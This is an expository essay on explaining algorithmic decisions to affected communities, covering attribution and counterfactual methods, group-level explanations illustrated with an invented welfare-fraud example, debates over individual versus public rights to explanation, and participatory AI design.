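# Explaining AI Decisions to Affected Communities

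## What does it mean to explain an AI decision to a community?

Banks, welfare offices, immigration departments and online platforms use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. A typical system turns facts about a person (age, income, address, past dealings with the organisation) into a score. If the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, the bank refuses the loan or the welfare office opens an investigation. Developers usually have a program learn the scoring rule from past cases instead of writing it themselves, and the rule can involve so many interacting quantities that even they cannot readily say why one person scored lower than another. Researchers in explainable AI, a branch of computer science, try to explain such differences.

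Methods for explaining AI decisions mostly address one decision subject at a time, meaning a person about whom an AI system makes or informs a decision. They produce individual explanations, which are accounts of why the system reached one decision about that person. Yet a single system may score every benefit claimant in a city, or every driver on a delivery platform, by the same rule. The people it affects form an affected community, whether or not they use the system or have ever met. It is not obvious what explaining the system to them would involve, because researchers use "group explanation" to mean several different things.

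### Two ways to explain one decision

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, giving each input a number for how much it contributed. Suppose a bank's model gives the average loan applicant a score of 0.60, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. One applicant scores 0.40. The attribution might assign −0.25 to her income and +0.05 to her low debts, which accounts for the whole gap: 0.60 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.40. Her income sank the application. SHAP, one of the most popular attribution methods, follows this plan for any number of inputs. In the notation of Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*,

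f(x₀) = E(f(X)) + Φ₁(x₀) + … + Φ_d(x₀)

where f(x₀) is the person's score, E(f(X)) is the average score, and each Φ is the contribution of one of the d inputs.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 a year and tells them it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. A counterfactual changes some facts about the person while holding the others constant, and ideally makes the smallest change that would flip the result. Often several different changes would flip it, and a person may learn more from seeing more than one. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show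 them what to change next time. None of these purposes requires the bank to reveal how its model works internally.

A true explanation of this sort applies to fewer other people than the person who gets it is likely to think. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with a salary of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, to whom the bank recommends a balance of $14,000. She may well assume that the same advice holds for others of about her age and means. It does if the model is simple, but if the model is complex, a neighbour with almost the same finances could save the same amount and still be refused. She could be refused too if she is two years older by the time she has the money. Attribution has the same weakness. In one of their examples, a model that predicts heart disease, age contributed positively for some patients and negatively for others of the same or nearly the same age.

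They propose printing, next to each explanation, a description of the other people it applies to. On their sample card, built from a German credit dataset, a refused applicant reads that similar applicants who are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have savings below 100 marks are refused for the same reason and given the same advice. The card already describes a group, even though it is addressed to one person.

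### From one decision to the whole model

Researchers call an explanation of a single case "local" and an explanation of the model's behaviour over all cases "global". *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) shows the difference with another refused loan. The applicant has little debt but a low income, and the model would probably refuse anyone on that income, whatever their age. Income is therefore a good local explanation, but it may be a poor global one because the result for other applicants can depend on how income combines with age and debt.

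Tools for explaining single decisions do not simply scale up to groups. Attributions can be averaged over thousands of people, but if the people differ enough, the average may fit none of them. Counterfactuals are even harder to combine. In *Group Explainability Through Local Approximation*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues regard them as inherently local. "Earn £15,000 more", for example, is advice to a particular person. They instead work at a "meso" level, between the single case and the whole model. Their algorithm sorts people into clusters and fits one simple model to each.

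*ReasonX* (2026) describes the research on group explanations as dealing with sub-populations of similar cases that receive the same prediction and share similar explanations. The people in such a group have similar data, but that alone doesn't make them a community. Residents of one street who face the same investigators but differ in age and income might end up in six different groups, each shared with strangers across the country. To find out how a model treats that street, an analyst has to specify the street first. *ReasonX* allows something close to this, since its user can define a group by conditions on the inputs before asking for the explanation.

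### About a group, to a group, by a group

An explanation *about* a group, called a group-level explanation from here on, describes how a system treats a set of people and why, which no single case shows. Austria's public employment service, for example, designed a model that predicted each job seeker's chance of finding work. *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, by Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, describes how the prediction was to determine who got support. People with a chance of at least 66% were to get none because they would manage alone, people below 25% were to get none because help seemed unlikely to work, and those in between were to get support. The model lowered a job seeker's predicted chance for being a woman, having care responsibilities or holding a non-European citizenship.

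An attribution for one woman might show that her sex lowered her score. Fahimi and colleagues hold that an explanation brings bias to light when it shows a system relying on an identity category, or a stand-in for one, without legal or ethical justification. But her attribution would not show how many women were excluded from the support scheme because their sex lowered their scores below 25%. To find that out, someone has to look at women as a group.

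An explanation *to* a group has a collective audience, such as a tenants' meeting, a trade union or a panel of citizens. Its content may be anything, including an account of one typical case. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues for such an audience in *Why explainable AI needs such a thing as Society* (2022). Explanations usually go to developers, professionals who work with the system, or the affected individual, none of whom is mainly concerned with collective interests. HIIG would add a "public advocate", such as a campaign group or a professional body, which would need information about the model as a whole as well as individual cases. The argument is strongest for decisions that look trivial one at a time. Nobody appeals against a single recommended post, but a platform's recommendations can help extremist groups grow. *Better Together?* (2024) considers a different collective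 audience, people with no AI training who must understand a system and decide whether a public institution should deploy it.

An explanation *by* a group is one that the affected people work out among themselves. Kou and Gui (2020), in *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation*, studied such explanations among players of the online game *League of Legends*, whose automated moderation system suspends accounts for abusive chat. Suspended players asked on a forum what had happened, some attaching their chat logs. Other players replied with explanations of which insults the community considers unacceptable, theories of how the system worked, and advice on appealing or staying out of trouble. Some theories were very exact. One player claimed that a punished account takes about three months to regain each level, and another called this "dangerously untrue". Neither the players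 nor Kou and Gui could check such figures against the real system.

A system can be easy to explain without anyone having explained it to the people it affects. Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort visitor-visa applications by complexity. Officials stated in a published impact assessment that the algorithm is not difficult to interpret or explain, and government reviewers praised the transparency of its design, a decision tree (a branching series of tests on the application). *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Applicants shared their bank balances, family ties and nationalities to try to guess what the department wants. One asked why an official had refused a transit visa to a friend who had C$1,500 for a four-hour layover.

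That evidence has two limitations. Only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 posts were on topics specific to visitor visas. The department also says that the algorithm automatically approves some applicants' eligibility but never refuses anyone, so people who reconstruct the reasons for a refusal are explaining an officer's judgement rather than the algorithm's, however carefully they reason together.

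A single explanation may be by a group, about it and to it. For example, a tenants' union could collect its members' letters, infer from them that a model singles out their estate, and present the finding at a public meeting. The explanation could still fail in any of these respects, because the inference might be wrong, the pattern might only reflect who joined the union, or the audience might not understand it.

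Research on explaining group recommendations has a similar name but addresses a different problem. When a family chooses a film together, a recommender system can merge the members' tastes into one list of suggestions. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (Stratigi, Bikakis and Stefanidis, 2026) explains such a list by identifying which films the family had to have watched or rated earlier for a given suggestion to appear. The family came together by choice, receives one result, and can ignore it. Benefit claimants receive hundreds of separate results from a system that nobody consulted them about. They may not know about the others affected, and they cannot decline an investigation.

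### A worked example

Explanations given to individuals can all be true and still leave out a lot, as an invented case shows. A welfare office uses a model to look for benefit fraud and investigates everyone it flags. The model flags anyone who moved home in the past year. Districts A and B each have 500 claimants, 10 of whom have committed fraud, and all 10 are recent movers. In A, the council has just emptied several blocks of flats for demolition, so 150 claimants have moved, compared with 50 in B.

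| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged | 150 | 50 |
| Real offenders (all flagged) | 10 | 10 |
| Innocent claimants flagged | 140 of 490 (28.6%) | 40 of 490 (8.2%) |

An innocent claimant in A is 3.5 times as likely to face an investigation as one in B, even though fraud is no more common in A. Investigators look into 14 innocent people in A for each offender they catch, compared with four in B.

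All 200 flagged people get a letter with a feature attribution, which assigns all the weight to the recent move, and a counterfactual: had you not moved, the model would not have flagged you. Both statements are true in every letter, and the letters in district A are identical to those in district B. A suspicious resident of A might ask a different counterfactual question: would the model have flagged her in district B? It would have, because the district is not among the model's inputs, and the standard definition requires holding the move constant when the district changes. Taken alone, that answer seems to clear the model.

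A global explanation also fails to show the disparity. "The model flags recent movers" describes the rule completely and accurately, but it does not mention districts. The rule produces a disparity because the council's demolition made many people in A move, and the disparity appears only when someone counts the flagged and the innocent in both districts. A group-level explanation of this case therefore needs the rule, the counts and the demolition.

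This does not settle whether the office is acting unfairly, but the residents cannot argue the question until somebody produces the table. The office can point out that the model caught every offender in both districts and treated all movers alike, and the residents can answer that the council made them move.

### Should individuals have to find the pattern?

Edwards and Veale (2018) made the best-known form of this complaint against the law in *Enslaving the Algorithm*. They doubted that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, contained a clear "right to an explanation", which many commentators hoped to find there, but their deeper objection would apply even if it did.

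An individual right to an explanation puts the work on the person harmed. She has to suspect that something is wrong, request the explanation, understand it and then challenge the decision, often without legal aid. Edwards and Veale point to Europeans' existing right to ask organisations for the data held on them. Very few ordinary people used it, and those who used it effectively were mostly journalists and insiders who knew how the organisation arranged its data. Even if she gets an explanation, it may not help her. Designers rarely write discrimination into a system on purpose, and inadvertent bias may become apparent only to someone who looks across all the users together. Edwards and Veale also mention adverts for help with criminal arrests that went only to people with "black-sounding" names. Each advert hardly affects its recipient's life, but together they may matter a great deal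 to the group.

They concluded that such a right could do harm by giving the impression that a remedy exists. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) they had called this the "transparency fallacy" and compared it to online consent, which people give by clicking past privacy policies they have not read. The fraud example supports their conclusion in one respect. If all 140 innocent people in district A appeal and win, the office corrects 140 decisions but has no particular reason to change the model, which will flag the next household that moves. *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations* (2025) extends the point to systems that generate images, where a purely individual approach misses harms that recur across a group. It proposes that groups file joint reports and that the institution be obliged to act once there are enough of them.

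Individual explanations remain necessary, whatever else people need. A claimant in district A whose interview is on Tuesday has to know that the move triggered it, so that she can bring the council's letter about the demolition. Knowing the ratio of 3.5 will not get her benefits restored. Mike (2026) similarly argues on legal grounds that explanation is legally necessary for people to contest automated decisions under the GDPR, though insufficient without safeguards such as genuine human oversight. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports that experts who were shown several explanations of a refused loan found the local ones clearer and more intuitive than the global ones, and preferred them. That result carries limited weight here because the experts were considering one applicant's refusal, for which a local explanation is the natural choice.

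The two kinds of explanation are also compatible. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2021) find the debate over the individual right "too narrow" and want organisations to produce explanations in several layers. According to *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, these layers include general information about the algorithm and group-based explanations. Pamuk, as well as Gillis and Simons, goes further and argues on democratic grounds that the public, in its own right, is owed an account of the whole system.

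People can also pool what they receive. Edwards and Veale accept that many individuals using their rights at once might come to understand a model as a whole, but they thought this unlikely to succeed because people already burdened by their own case would have to organise a collective one as well. Volunteers had installed a browser tool to record the political adverts they saw during a British election, and the resulting count was partial and unrepresentative. Later efforts to pool records provide more information, but the fraud example shows a limit that better organising cannot remove. If all 150 flagged claimants in district A compared their letters, they would see that every one of them had recently moved. They would still know nothing about district B or the 350 neighbours whom the model did not flag, because the welfare office holds those figures.

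## Who is owed an explanation, the person or the public?

Whether the welfare office has to release those figures depends on whom it owes an explanation. It can fully explain to a flagged claimant why the model flagged her without mentioning her neighbours. If it also owes the public an explanation, it has to account for how the model treats everyone, which includes releasing the counts for both districts.

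### From power to publicity

Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that explanations are owed mainly to the public. His argument starts from power, which he defines as one party's ability to shape another's prospects, options or attitudes when the other cannot do the same in return. Computer systems let a few people exercise this power over a great many. For example, some US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, to inform decisions about detention before trial. The head of the company behind COMPAS can influence these decisions across many jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Influence on that scale used to require going through legislatures or courts. Lazar is concerned with such power when people use it to govern, meaning to settle, implement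 and enforce an institution's norms.

Lazar's next premise is that good results alone do not justify governing power, even when a dictator is wise and kind. When some people have power over others, those people are less secure against interference and lack equal standing with the powerful, and the society as a whole does not govern itself. To answer these complaints, the powerful must use their power in the right way, which he calls procedural legitimacy, and must have the right to use it, which he calls proper authority. Legitimacy requires limits on what they may do, clear rules that people know in advance and that officials apply consistently, and some way to challenge decisions. Authority to govern comes from democratic authorisation.

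Legitimacy and authority both depend on publicity. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a resident to pick up litter she did not drop. Neither she nor a passer-by can tell whether the constable has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any. Limits on power are similarly useless if nobody can check whether the powerful observe them. His publicity requirement is therefore that the people who authorise power must be able to determine whether those who hold it are using it legitimately and with proper authority.

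People need explanations that a reasonably competent citizen can use. The powerful don't have to tailor them to each person's abilities, but an explanation that only experts can follow is not enough.

Lazar thinks the duty to explain is owed primarily to the political community. The person subject to the decision also has a claim, since the system constrains her freedom. But suppose an office cuts off a claimant's benefits without the authority to do so, and the claimant was committing fraud. She may have no valid complaint, because the outcome was correct, but everyone else does, because together they have a right to decide who exercises power over them and how.

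It also follows that nobody has to explain every decision. The community must be able to get an explanation when it asks for one, and an account of the whole decision system will often be enough. That account may even be more urgent than explanations of single decisions where each decision matters little but their combined effect is large, as when a platform chooses which posts to promote. Citizens need to know which rules the system applies. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, calculated welfare debts with an averaging rule that it should not have used. Citizens also need to know what data the system learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the inputs would flip the result, and who made the choices behind it and on whose authority. Lazar does not ask for the mathematics of the model.

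One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since a sensible patient prefers the treatment that works better to the one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials, and doctors whom patients have reason to trust and whose interests match their own, while public decision systems often have none of these. When a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts a rearrest, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Lazar accepts that this reply leaves room for opaque systems tested as thoroughly as a drug.

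### A claim that each person holds

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from what a person needs to deal with an institution she cannot avoid. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the dismissed teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. They lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in the rules, plan their behaviour around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

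On this account, an interest supports a right only if it is weighty, widely shared and under threat, if the right is necessary to protect it, and if nobody could reasonably reject the burden the right imposes. Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people a high-level statement of the rules, the main reasons for them, and information about what generally causes the results that the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. Institutions also owe people free access to experts, much as welfare systems assign caseworkers. Because of the burden, Vredenburgh does not demand a detailed history of each decision.

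Kyle Behm's case shows why the reasons matter. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most rejected applicants do not have a lawyer in the family, and they could not tell from a score alone that anything was wrong. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job. An expert who advised many such applicants for free could also notice a pattern that no single applicant could see.

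Vredenburgh and Lazar therefore agree more than they seem to. Both ask for rules and reasons instead of the model's internal workings, and both often accept an account of how the system generally decides. They disagree about who can demand an explanation. If a lawful and open system makes a mistake about one claimant, she still has to get it corrected, so she keeps her right to an explanation even if the public has everything it needs.

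Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers what should happen when someone rejects the explanation for a decision. A bank might defend its credit scores by citing the past success of its methods, the scientific rigour of its psychometric test or even divine providence. Judging that defence by the bank's own standards would make accountability a formality, but judging it by the applicant's would let her veto even an accurate and ethically responsible system. Binns's solution is public reason, the idea that people who exercise power must justify it in terms that all reasonable members of society could accept. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher John Rawls, such reasons appeal only to generally accepted beliefs, common sense and uncontroversial science, and not to one religion or moral philosophy. The standard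 also applies to decision subjects, so a tenant who used to get preferential treatment because of his religion cannot complain when a new scoring system stops giving it to him.

In the fraud example, this standard would exclude few of the arguments that matter. Reasonable people could accept both the office's need to catch fraud and the residents' complaint about the demolition, yet disagree about which should prevail. Pamuk similarly objects in *Beyond Transparency* (2025) that a standard placed beyond political dispute turns citizens into passive recipients of justifications. She wants citizens to argue with officials in public, about reasons that may well be partisan, and to be able to impose sanctions.

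### How an explanation can shift power

Pamuk judges an explanation by what it lets people do and what it lets others do to them. She imagines a child-protection system that gives parents counterfactual explanations, such as that they would keep their child if they gave up alcohol or moved house. This gives parents a way to get something they badly want, but they cannot check the advice or see what other changes would have worked, and with so much at stake they can hardly ignore it. The people who design and run the system gain power over how families live, and poor families are the most likely to be affected. A counterfactual also presents the problem as the family's, which puts responsibility on the parents rather than on those who set the system's terms. When parents comply, they improve the model's accuracy, which makes the system harder to reform.

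Human social workers make demands like these too. Pamuk replies that parents can argue with a person, and that a person's advice is more likely to make sense to them. Her criticism is weaker where someone uses a counterfactual to prepare an appeal instead of changing how she lives. The claimant in district A could use one this way.

Publishing technical details creates a different dependence, on the experts who interpret them. When a model is too complex to read, experts commonly build a simpler one that imitates it and report which inputs mattered most. Someone has to decide what the simpler model may leave out, and someone has to explain the results to the public. Officials often do not understand the systems they use, so they hire outside experts, frequently from the company that built the system. Existing accountability arrangements do not cover these experts, who influence both the government's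 decisions and what the public hears about those decisions.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about the model that helps its staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It published much of its data, described its methods and commissioned outside evaluations. The model's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, but other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions that had shrunk only because staff distrusted the predictions. Pamuk observes that the dispute has stayed among academics and that county officials have not defended their choices in a forum that the affected families could reach. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of its AI systems, similarly warns that disclosure can leave the public to hold government accountable without giving it the means to do so. These findings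 don't justify secrecy, because researchers would have had much less evidence to debate without the county's data.

### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk's alternative is a system-level justification, in which the officials who buy and use a decision system have to defend the whole system publicly. They explain its purpose, what it optimises, and whom it benefits and burdens, and justify these choices by stated standards. The public then judges their defence. Her most instructive case is from the Covid-19 pandemic, which forced the UK government to cancel A-levels, the exams that help decide who gets into university. The government used an algorithm to assign grades instead.

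The algorithm predicted each student's grades from the school's past distribution of grades, past exam results in the subject, and the student's rank within the school. Put simply, if a school usually earned two top grades in a subject, only its two highest-ranked students could expect one, even if a third was just as good. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst.

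Pamuk distinguishes five aspects of a decision that someone could justify. Applied to A-levels, they come out roughly as follows.

| Aspect | What officials would have to justify |
|---|---|
| The individual result | Why this student received a B |
| The decision rule | Why a student's rank and the school's past grades should determine the result |
| The target | Why the system should limit grade inflation and keep grades close to past averages |
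| The training | How, and how well, the developers fitted the algorithm to that target |
| The effects on society | Which schools and students gained or lost, and why that was acceptable |

Counterfactuals explain an individual result and technical transparency explains the rule behind it, but Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the algorithm's target, training and effects. Officials can usually show that an algorithm followed a rule, since an algorithm is by definition a rule, but showing this doesn't explain how the system redistributes advantages. With machine learning, even the developers may not understand why a particular input predicts the outcome, and more disclosure will not help them understand it. They can still say what they were trying to achieve, what they gave up to achieve it, and who is worse off as a result.

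If the students had received counterfactuals in time to act on them, a strong student at a state school would have learned that he needed better marks or a higher rank. That would have meant more work for the people the algorithm had treated worst. A list of variables and weights would have shown that school size affected the grades, but not whether this was a real pattern or a flaw in the design. The government did explain its aims, which were to reduce grade inflation and preserve past averages, and how they had led to choices that penalised some kinds of school. According to Pamuk, this allowed the public to trace the losses to particular decisions and the people who made them. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned.

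The grading case supports Pamuk's argument less firmly than she suggests. Students could see that their grades were lower than expected, and many might have protested whatever the government said about its aims. As Pamuk acknowledges, the algorithm did not use machine learning, so the case cannot show whether officials can defend a system whose rule makes no intuitive sense. Her other two cases do involve AI of that kind, but there she describes justifications that officials never gave.

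Pamuk also uses the A-levels case against Lazar. The education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by any legally protected category such as race or sex. She thinks it passes Lazar's tests, yet the public condemned it as unfair. In her view, he treats accountability as lawyers do, by checking conduct against existing standards, when the public should also be able to set the standards. Lazar can partly answer this. He objects to unequal treatment on any morally irrelevant ground, not only those listed in law, and the grades of earlier students at a school are arguably irrelevant to a current student's grade. He also denies that a justification is enough, because a government can defend a good outcome without showing how it reached the decision or whether it had the authority to make it. Still, proper procedure does not settle whether state-school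 students should bear the burden of controlling grade inflation, and Pamuk is right that citizens need information about the algorithm's effects before they can argue about that.

### When the majority is content

A justification can satisfy most of the public and do nothing for the people who bear the burden. Pamuk allows officials to appeal to their own party's values, and a government might win an election by promising tough fraud checks that fall mainly on one district. People without a vote, such as foreign students, are in a worse position because they are not part of the electorate that officials answer to. In 2025 the US State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked in the first month and a half. The A-level protests are a poor guide here because far too many students lost out for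 a government to ignore.

Lazar can reply that publicity does not work by majority vote. Any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to check the system, and a minority can take what it finds to the courts, the press or the opposition. But nobody has to act on those findings, and people outside the community gain little. Vredenburgh's right to explanation offers better protection because each person subject to the institution holds it, whatever the majority thinks. Binns's standard also helps, because a defence of the system fails if the people who bear the burden could reasonably reject it, however many others accept it.

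The best answer is that both are owed one, and an institution cannot meet one claim by meeting the other. A resident of district A can demand, in her own right, to know the rule and the reasons for it. The office owes everyone, including her, the figures for both districts, though someone still has to represent the district when it uses them.

### Will people game the system?

Officials worry that people will exploit what they learn. Experts interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, expected people to game the systems and to bring so many challenges that they might overwhelm an institution which explained itself properly. De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, concluded that full transparency was feasible only for oversight bodies, at least for now. Lazar partly agrees. He thinks gaming is mainly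 a reason against explaining a system to its decision subjects, and that the community's representatives can receive the explanation on its behalf, as legislators might examine a military AI system behind closed doors. The residents of district A would then have to rely on a committee to ask about them. The committee would need expert advisers, which would bring back the dependence that Pamuk complains of.

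When deciding what to disclose, an institution should ask which facts a cheat could use. Someone planning benefit fraud could put off moving if he learned that the model flags recent movers, but it would not help him to know that innocent people in district A are 3.5 times as likely to face an investigation. Much of a system-level justification consists of facts that would not help a cheat. The stated target is an exception, because people can exploit it once they know what a search engine or a ranking rewards. Vredenburgh suggests telling people what causes the outcome an institution wants instead of which proxies it measures. For example, a university that knows a ranking counts recreational facilities may build a gym and leave its students no better off.

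People adapt to a decision rule even when it is secret. One expert in *Two Means to an End Goal* pointed out that citizens who receive a badly justified decision change their behaviour to suit their own theory of the algorithm, much as the Canadian visa applicants on Reddit tried to do. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosing the proxies and procedures behind decisions exposes and deters bias and lets people challenge errors. An office that wants to withhold its rule should therefore have to show that gaming would do more harm than losing these benefits.

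### Do private firms owe the same?

Binns accepts that governments may have to meet stricter standards than companies. Nobody elected a bank or a delivery platform, and customers can in principle go elsewhere. Lazar answers that some companies govern. States have left much of the enforcement of online copyright to the large platforms, which typically escape liability if they promptly block pirated material. The platforms protect themselves by blocking too much, and so rewrite copyright law without the authority to do it. In other areas they make the rules because no government has. Lazar doubts that users' consent to the terms of service can give them that authority. Giving up digital life is too great a sacrifice to be a reasonable alternative, and the data one user shares can reveal things about other people who never agreed.

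This argument fits a dominant platform better than a lender with many competitors, which has power over an applicant but may not govern her in Lazar's sense. Vredenburgh's right extends further, to private institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including those that distribute goods important to justice, such as credit. Vredenburgh also gives the example of platforms that automatically remove workers whose ratings fall below a certain level. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise treats opacity as a defect in both private and public power. It calls for a governing framework that ordinary people can understand, but does not require that anyone be able to analyze every output in detail.

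A firm could meet that demand by publishing what its system optimises and how the results affect different groups. Holding the firm accountable for those results would be harder. Officials who give Pamuk's kind of justification can lose their posts if the public rejects it, but drivers cannot vote out a platform's managers. Their judgement will have little effect unless a regulator, a court or a strong union takes it up.

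## Who counts as the affected community, and who can speak for it?

A regulator or a union can act on a complaint only if somebody brings one, and people complain together only if they know what they have in common. Many of the flagged claimants in district A are women, some belong to a tenants' union, and all live in the same district and moved home in the past year. They therefore belong to several kinds of group, some of which can defend themselves much better than others.

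### Four kinds of group

Legally protected groups share a characteristic that anti-discrimination law lists, such as sex, ethnicity or disability. A woman can challenge a rule that puts women at a disadvantage without first organising other women. But the courts draw these groups narrowly. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes the *Parris* case, in which a pension scheme paid a surviving civil partner only if the couple had formed their partnership before the age of 60. The claimant could not have done so because civil partnerships were not yet legal. The European Court of Justice refused to recognise a new category that combined age with sexual orientation.

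People choose to join organised groups such as trade unions and patients' associations. These groups have officers who can speak for them, and some can bargain. In the 1970s and 80s, researchers in Scandinavia helped unions learn about new workplace technology and negotiate with employers over it. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports that histories of participatory research most often start with this work.

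People who live in the same place can meet and compare letters, but they may have little else in common. In district A, 350 of the 500 claimants were never flagged, and many of their neighbours claim no benefits.

Other groups of people exist only because a model sorts them together. Wachter calls these "algorithmic groups". Some are easy to understand, such as dog owners or video gamers, although the law does not protect them. Others are based on signals that have no everyday name, such as patterns of clicking. Lenders can assess borrowers by how fast they scroll through a website or whether they use capital letters in a form. People who scroll at the same speed have no association and would not think to start one.

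### Groups whose members do not know they belong

To act together, people have to know that their group exists and who else is in it. Someone who is refused a loan because of her scrolling sees only the refusal, as does everyone else refused for the same reason. The group may also change as the model learns from new data. The lender has little reason to find out who is in the group, since the model works without that knowledge.

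People grouped by an algorithm need an outsider to bring them together, much as owners of a car with a faulty seat belt need a lawyer to assemble them for a class action. Usually only the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has the records to do this. Advocates of "group privacy" argue that these groups have an interest of their own in what organisations infer about them. A moderate version of this idea would require organisations to keep people informed about the groups they are sorted into, and a stronger version would let people control the sorting.

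Wachter doubts that information alone would help much. A job applicant who learns that software tracks her eyes during an interview still cannot control how they move. This objection is strong if telling her is meant to help her get the job, but weaker if it is meant to let applicants object together, because people can campaign against a criterion that none of them can change. The movers in district A cannot undo the demolition, but they can protest that the office counts it against them. They also have the advantage of living near one another. The 50 movers in district B may share nothing except the flag, and will probably never meet unless the office tells them they were flagged.

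### Who gets invited

Even when a group is easy to identify, somebody has to decide which of its members to ask. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined recruitment in 37 participatory AI projects. People who would use the system's output took part in 24 projects and people who supplied or labelled data took part in 23, but decision subjects took part in only 14. Researchers started recruitment in 24 projects, and participants started it in five. Kim and colleagues chose the projects to show a variety of methods, so these proportions may not hold across the field.

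They also interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal contacts. One warned that with such contacts "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests", but calling strangers often failed, partly because people distrusted the university. Another regretted leaving out a whole group of stakeholders, whose inclusion could have added years to the project because of ethics approval and other obstacles. Some people cannot take part in their own right. A researcher on a public-sector project, interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, a 2023 study discussed below, said that children are stakeholders but the law gives them no say. Birhane and colleagues observe that open invitations typically miss the worst-off, who may read poorly, lack time or know nobody in the right networks.

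Recruiting through an organisation solves some of these problems, and 22 of the 37 projects did it. A charity or union already has people's trust and can spare staff for meetings, but it also has its own priorities. The tenants' union in district A might press hardest for compensation for the demolition, while members who have lost their benefits care most about getting them back. Recent immigrants on the same estate might fear that any publicity will bring more checks. Birhane and colleagues warn that the word "community" can hide such differences in power. They give the example of British colonial administrators in the 1920s, who ruled through local chiefs and could therefore present their own rule as a form of local participation.

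A random draw prevents officials from choosing agreeable spokespeople, but it can leave the people worst affected heavily outnumbered. If the welfare office drew a panel of 20 from the 1,000 claimants in both districts, the panel would include, on average, about three of the 140 innocent people flagged in district A. Such a panel could reasonably advise on whether claimants in general accept the system. To learn what the system does to people it wrongly flags, the office would have to seek them out. It should record where they disagree instead of asking one person for the community's view.

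### From being informed to holding power

*The Right to AI* (2025) summarises Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", whose eight rungs rank the ways officials involve the public by how much power citizens gain. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" people without giving them any influence. Arnstein classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because they can look like involvement while officials keep the decision to themselves. The top rungs, which include partnership and citizen control, give citizens real power.

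If the welfare office published its rule about recent movers, it would be informing the residents. If it held a meeting and took notes, it would be consulting them. If it gave them one seat on a board that could always outvote them, it would be placating them. Partnership might mean that the office could not change the model without the residents' agreement.

On this ladder, even a good explanation reaches only the third rung. *The urban right to AI* (2026) counts transparency reports as tokenistic when they create no enforceable right to influence the system. But people with power need information too. Residents with a veto could hardly use it well without the figures for both districts. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) includes both being informed and having agency among the ideals that meaningful participation has to meet.

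### How much power participants get

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) analysed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them influence the model, such as its inputs or decision threshold. None let participants rule out using AI. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

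Twelve researchers interviewed for the same study explained some of this. Companies required projects to serve their performance targets, and academics had to publish quickly and find money for students. Several had wanted to give participants more influence than their organisations would allow.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) is more encouraging. Mushkani classed 39 of its 131 projects as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only six as public consultation. Participants helped formulate the problem in 85 projects. The contrast with the 2023 study results largely from how Mushkani chose the projects. Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for participants to influence decisions, which excluded many token exercises. The collection therefore shows that stronger participation is possible, but not how common it is.

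Kim and colleagues also placed 10 of their 37 projects near the top of the ladder, as ones that participants "own". But they put several of these 10 in weaker categories as well, because one project can treat different participants differently.

In the two larger surveys, participants seldom had any say over the model. They could influence it in 10% of the 80 papers in one survey. In the other, Mushkani found participation in model training in 12% of the 131 projects and in model development in 7%. For the welfare office, these are the stages at which someone decides to count a recent move as a sign of fraud.

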